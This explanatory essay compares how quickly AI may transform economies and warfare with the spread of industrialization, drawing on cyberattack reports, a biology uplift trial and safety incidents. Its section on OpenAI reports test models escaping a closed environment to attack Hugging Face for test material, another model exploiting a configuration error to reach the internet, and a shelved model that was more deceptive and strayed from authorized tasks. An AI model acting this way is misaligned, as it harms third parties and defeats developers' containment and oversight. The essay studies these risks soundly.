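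The argument for a shorter delay starts from how fast AI's contribution to research is growing. According to a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the amount of mental work that AI systems can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. If AI did 1% as much research as humans in one year, at that rate it would do 20% as much the next year and four times as much the year after. Someone judging AI in the first year would see almost no contribution, even though AI would be doing more research than humans two years later.

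Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the progress takes a hundred times the research. Once AI matches all human researchers, its research effort would grow a hundredfold in about a year and a half if it grew twentyfold a year, or in a little over four years if it grew only threefold.

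This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse think their conclusion holds under pessimistic assumptions. A post introducing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says it holds even if AI does not improve its own software, developers soon stop adding computing power, and algorithms improve more slowly than now. But it depends on AI being able to replace human researchers, because if AI does only part of the job, people still do the rest at their usual speed.

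Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is getting closer to that point, though nobody has measured how close. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

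There is also some evidence about AI's effect on the people who build it. The *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a group that tests AI systems, describes new data suggesting that recent models make software developers noticeably faster, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. In July, METR (2026) cited two estimates based on researchers' own reports: a speed-up of around four times in Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, and around two times in METR's own work. Both estimates came with strong warnings, and it is very hard to run an experiment that would give a reliable figure.

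Even if an estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers' work were correct, research as a whole would not speed up by the same amount. A researcher might spend half the day writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding four times faster but doesn't shorten the waiting, the day's work takes 62.5% as long, so the overall speed-up is only 1.6 times. These estimates are therefore consistent with a clear acceleration of AI research, but fall far short of a century of progress in a decade across all technology.

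### What could still slow AI

The need for **physical production** delayed industry's effect on war more than anything else. Steam could not supply an army until people had laid thousands of kilometres of track and learned to make cheap steel. AI needs chip factories and data centres, which take years to build, and AI weapons need aircraft, vehicles or guns. Some of that hardware is now quick to make. Ukraine reported building more than two million drones in 2024, having built very few before 2022. Software needs no factory of its own, so once someone has trained a model, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

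Energy also limited steam power, because early engines burned so much coal. Large data centres need as much electricity as a city, and connecting one to the grid can take years. Limited electricity constrains the total amount of AI in use more than the abilities of a single system, so it would slow a general transformation of the economy more than it would slow an attack.

Physical testing takes time, as it did in BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst. AI can propose candidates faster, and computers can simulate some of the trials, but drugs still have to be tested in patients and missiles in flight. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check the result within minutes, which is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in those fields.

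Organizations and laws slowed industry as well. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads and required someone to walk ahead to warn other traffic. Parliament did not lift these restrictions until 1896. Austria and Russia needed new conscription laws before their railways could carry mass armies. Hospitals, courts and defence ministries today have rules that could slow AI in a similar way, and many of those rules exist for good reasons.

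But governments suspend such rules in wartime. In 1917 and 1918 the American War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial areas to save it for arms factories, and pressure from the war, Congress and the president finally led the US Navy to adopt radio fully. The pace of adoption in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to how fast a frightened government would adopt AI. Physical obstacles matter most in a war, because a government cannot get a chip factory built quickly just by changing the law.

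### What happens to the 150 years

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold acceleration. If everything that led to the world wars had happened ten times as fast, the delay would have been 15 years instead of 150.

For AI, the fifteen years cannot be counted from 2012, because the acceleration has to start first. If it starts in 2030, AI will have had 18 years at the ordinary pace. The remaining 132 of the 150 years would take 13.2 years at ten times that pace, so the delay would end in 2043.

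A more serious problem is that some steps don't speed up. Let *s* be the share of the original 150 years spent on those steps, and let *m* be the factor by which the others speed up. If the steps happen one after another, the new delay is 150 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*m*) years.

| Share that keeps its old pace | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 1.5 years |
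| 10% | 29 years | 16 years |
| 25% | 49 years | 39 years |
| 50% | 83 years | 76 years |

If only a tenth of the process keeps its old pace, the delay is almost twice as long as the simple conversion implies. If half does, speeding up the other half a hundredfold instead of tenfold shortens the delay by just seven years. So MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right about research while Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the economy takes decades to change.

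Nobody knows how much of the delay would come from slow steps, and the share differs from one danger to another. A cyberattack might involve hardly any, while a war between robot armies would require many factories. The industrial record gives only a rough idea. Armies got the quick-firing gun about 128 years after Watt's patent, and the First World War began 17 years later. If the first period had gone ten times faster and the second had kept its pace, the delay would have been about 30 years instead of 145.

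The formula also leaves out institutions whose job is to prevent the catastrophe. A slow defence ministry lengthens the delay if it holds up the purchase of new weapons, but a slow treaty negotiation only leaves people unprotected for longer. In 1899 governments met at The Hague to agree on limits to warfare, including a ban on shells that spread poison gas, and they met again in 1907. If weapons had been developing ten times as fast while diplomats worked at their usual speed, those eight years would have covered eighty years of military technology. By the second meeting, the delegates would have faced the weapons of 1979, including intercontinental missiles with several nuclear warheads each.

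## What AI's record so far shows

For most of AI's history, systems could do little on their own. A 1960s chess program or a 2015 spam filter performed one narrow task. Agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps, such as writing programs, running them and fixing what fails, are much newer.

METR estimated in March 2025 that the best model of the time could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By February 2026, its estimate for the best model had risen to more than a working day, though with a very wide margin of error. These are the times a person would need, and an agent may finish sooner. The estimates show roughly when agents became able to do substantial work without help.

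| Onset | Years to December 2026 | Share of those years with hour-long agents | Share with day-long agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 2% | 1% |
| Deep learning, 2012 | 14 | 12% | 6% |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 | 43% | 20% |

For more than half a century after 1956, researchers mainly built programs that played games, recognized speech or followed rules written by experts. After 2012, AI sorted photographs, translated text and chose what people saw on social media. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, then gave hundreds of millions of people a system that could write and answer questions. The record since 1956 is the longest but least relevant, while the record since ChatGPT's release covers only four years, and agents capable of doing an hour of human work existed for less than half of that period. So many people used AI in those four years that common faults had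 plenty of chances to appear, but there were far fewer chances to see rare faults or dangers that depend on capable agents.

### Attacks on computers

AI-assisted cyberattacks grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the increase from September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how the attackers work. They use programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a break-in step by step. Developers designed these programs to help organizations test their own defences, but attackers run them on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on commercial models through illegal resellers.

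The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The warning reports campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The attackers automated several stages of these campaigns, from searching for weak points to copying out data. The FBI advises organizations to cancel stolen passwords automatically, because these attacks move much faster than those carried out by humans. It did not name the victims or the culprits, as Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Officials attributed most of the technology outages of the preceding weeks to technical faults, so those don't belong in the count.

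The NCSC says the attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness, and their tools do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. Standard security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. The tools also generate so much traffic that defenders can easily detect them, though later versions may be quieter. In its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

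AI attacks have so far mostly used familiar methods, which is only somewhat reassuring. The shells and bullets of 1914 were mostly familiar too, but armies had far more of them than in earlier wars. If AI similarly multiplies ordinary attacks, the damage could grow a great deal without any new method.

Governments expected AI to change hacking but were slow to notice when it did. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Three weeks later the NCSC announced that attacks had been rising since September, so anyone relying on the official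 record in early November would have missed an increase that had begun two months earlier.

Companies' own records are also incomplete. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It cannot see what people do with open models on their own computers, so its count leaves out many of the attacks the NCSC describes.

### AI in war

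AI is most directly linked to deaths in war, where Project Maven has helped to target air strikes and self-steering drones have been used in Ukraine. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that the program was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

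There is no reliable way to count how many of the people killed in these wars would have lived if the armies had not used AI. People approved the strikes, and the bombs were ordinary ones. The deaths would count as war deaths in Steinhardt's list of catastrophes, as those of 1939–1945 do. It would therefore be wrong to say that AI's record contains no deaths.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

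Nobody is known to have used AI to start an epidemic, but so few people would try that the absence of an attack is weak evidence about whether AI could help. An experiment can provide better evidence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted tasks modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how, and the AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

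Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted about 21 and 9 people, respectively (27% and 12%). The shortfall in both groups suggests that the practical work was much harder for beginners than experts expected. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI did help with parts of the work. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. The researchers estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 times, a slight hindrance, to 2.6 times. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing them.

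The trial tested mid-2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which developers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most beginners to do this work within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026 or what a trained biologist could do with them.

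### Escapes and repairs at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, in a closed environment. The models got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain material for completing the test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed attacks that models carried out on their own, but those models already had internet access.

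OpenAI paused some of its training on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026) that OpenAI had reduced the number of connections a model could use to get out, but kept some for purposes such as logging.

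In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October with their internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In November, OpenAI described its wider safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. One can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

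OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

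These events are better support for OpenAI's case for learning from experience than a year without incidents would be. The faults appeared in a form people could survive, and the company changed its methods within weeks and dropped a planned release. But OpenAI applied its own standards, and the September incident came only about two months after the first.

### How far the record can be trusted

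AI only partly meets the three conditions for learning from a safe record: similar systems, early faults and repairs that carry over.

AI systems do not stay similar for long. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before Hong's eight-week trial ended. OpenAI hopes to write safety cases, which other industries use to argue from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Several years of safe chatbot use are therefore good evidence about chatbots, but less useful for judging an agent that can break into other companies' computers.

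Some faults do show early. Tests exposed GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour before the public could use it, and the attack on Hugging Face was small enough to serve as a warning. The timing of deliberate misuse, however, depends on when attackers start using a tool. Military failures may stay secret for years, and some will appear only in a war between well-armed states, when the harm would be severe.

Repairs have a mixed record. Closing some of the routes to the internet in the summer did not stop a model from finding another in September. Cutting off the internet altogether should work better on later models, because it doesn't depend on how a particular model behaves. But it can protect only training, since people want released agents to use the internet for them. The known repairs against cyberattacks mostly still work, but thousands of organizations have to make them separately, and attackers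 need only find those that haven't.

### 1780, 1850 or 1910

AI today may be like industry in 1780, with almost all of its effects still to come, or like industry in 1910, with the means for a catastrophe already in place and only political decisions preventing it.

| Year | State of industry | For the comparison | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | Watt's engines had been at work for four years, mainly pumping water | Capable agents are less than two years old | Armies and hundreds of millions of people already use AI |
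| 1850 | Britain had about 10,000 kilometres of railway, but no army had made major use of railways in war | AI is widespread but mostly speeds up existing work | Armies already use AI to help choose targets |
| 1910 | The great powers had the guns, railways and conscripts for a war like that of 1914 | Criminals and states already have working attack tools | Nobody has shown that AI gives them a new way to kill millions |

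In the economy and most military uses, AI seems closest to where industrialization was in 1850. The technology works and many people have it, but few organizations have rebuilt themselves around it. AI cyberattacks are closer to the 1910 stage, because attackers already have the tools and are using them. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* that agents are making rapid progress in realistic attack scenarios. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

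A serious weakness of the comparison with 1850 is that steam power could not make war as deadly as it later became until people developed better weapons, whereas AI has arrived in a world that already has mass armies and thousands of nuclear warheads. AI could contribute to a catastrophe by changing how people use those weapons, without supplying any new ones.

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when leaders think a new technology will give them a quick victory. Germany's railways and factories made its leaders overconfident before 1914, and AI might lead a government to believe it could eliminate an enemy's leadership in one fast strike. The commentary gives several more examples, including the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but leaves out cases where leaders had a promising new weapon and kept the peace, so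 it can't show how often such confidence leads to war. German generals in 1914 were also afraid that Russia was growing stronger. Still, if the argument is right, AI could be dangerous even if it worked poorly, as long as leaders believed it worked well.

### The missing pieces

Other routes to a catastrophe do seem to need complementary technologies, or changes in how people use AI, that are not yet in place.

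| What a catastrophe might need | What is known by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents that work reliably for weeks without help | The best models can do some day-long tasks but also fail at many |
| Attack tools that defenders cannot easily detect | Present tools are noisy, which may change |
| Practical laboratory skill, or machines that replace it | Mid-2025 models gave beginners modest help at most, and newer ones may give more |
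| Autonomous weapons in very large numbers | Ukraine builds drones by the million, but pilots still guide most of them for most of the flight |
| Governments willing to let AI decide when to use force | The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons |

No single catastrophe would need all of these. A disaster caused by software might need only the first two, while a war between robot armies would also need factories. The list may also be wrong. A similar list for industry written in 1850 would almost certainly have left out synthetic ammonia, and might have included weapons that never became practical, such as an electric death ray.

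People who expect AI to spread slowly can take the missing pieces as good news. Each one gives governments time and a place to intervene, for example by screening laboratory orders or limiting what autonomous weapons may do.

Manheim's argument makes the same list less reassuring. If a catastrophe needs something that doesn't yet exist, the past fourteen years are like the decades before the railway, and the danger has not yet been tested.

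Both readings can be correct, and the remaining dispute is over how long each piece will take. Large numbers of autonomous weapons need factories and money, which makes them easier to see coming. Agents' reliability can change with the next model, and METR estimates that the move from hour-long tasks to day-long ones took only about eleven months. Repeating Hong's trial with late-2026 models and more participants would reveal more about laboratory skill than several more years without an attack.
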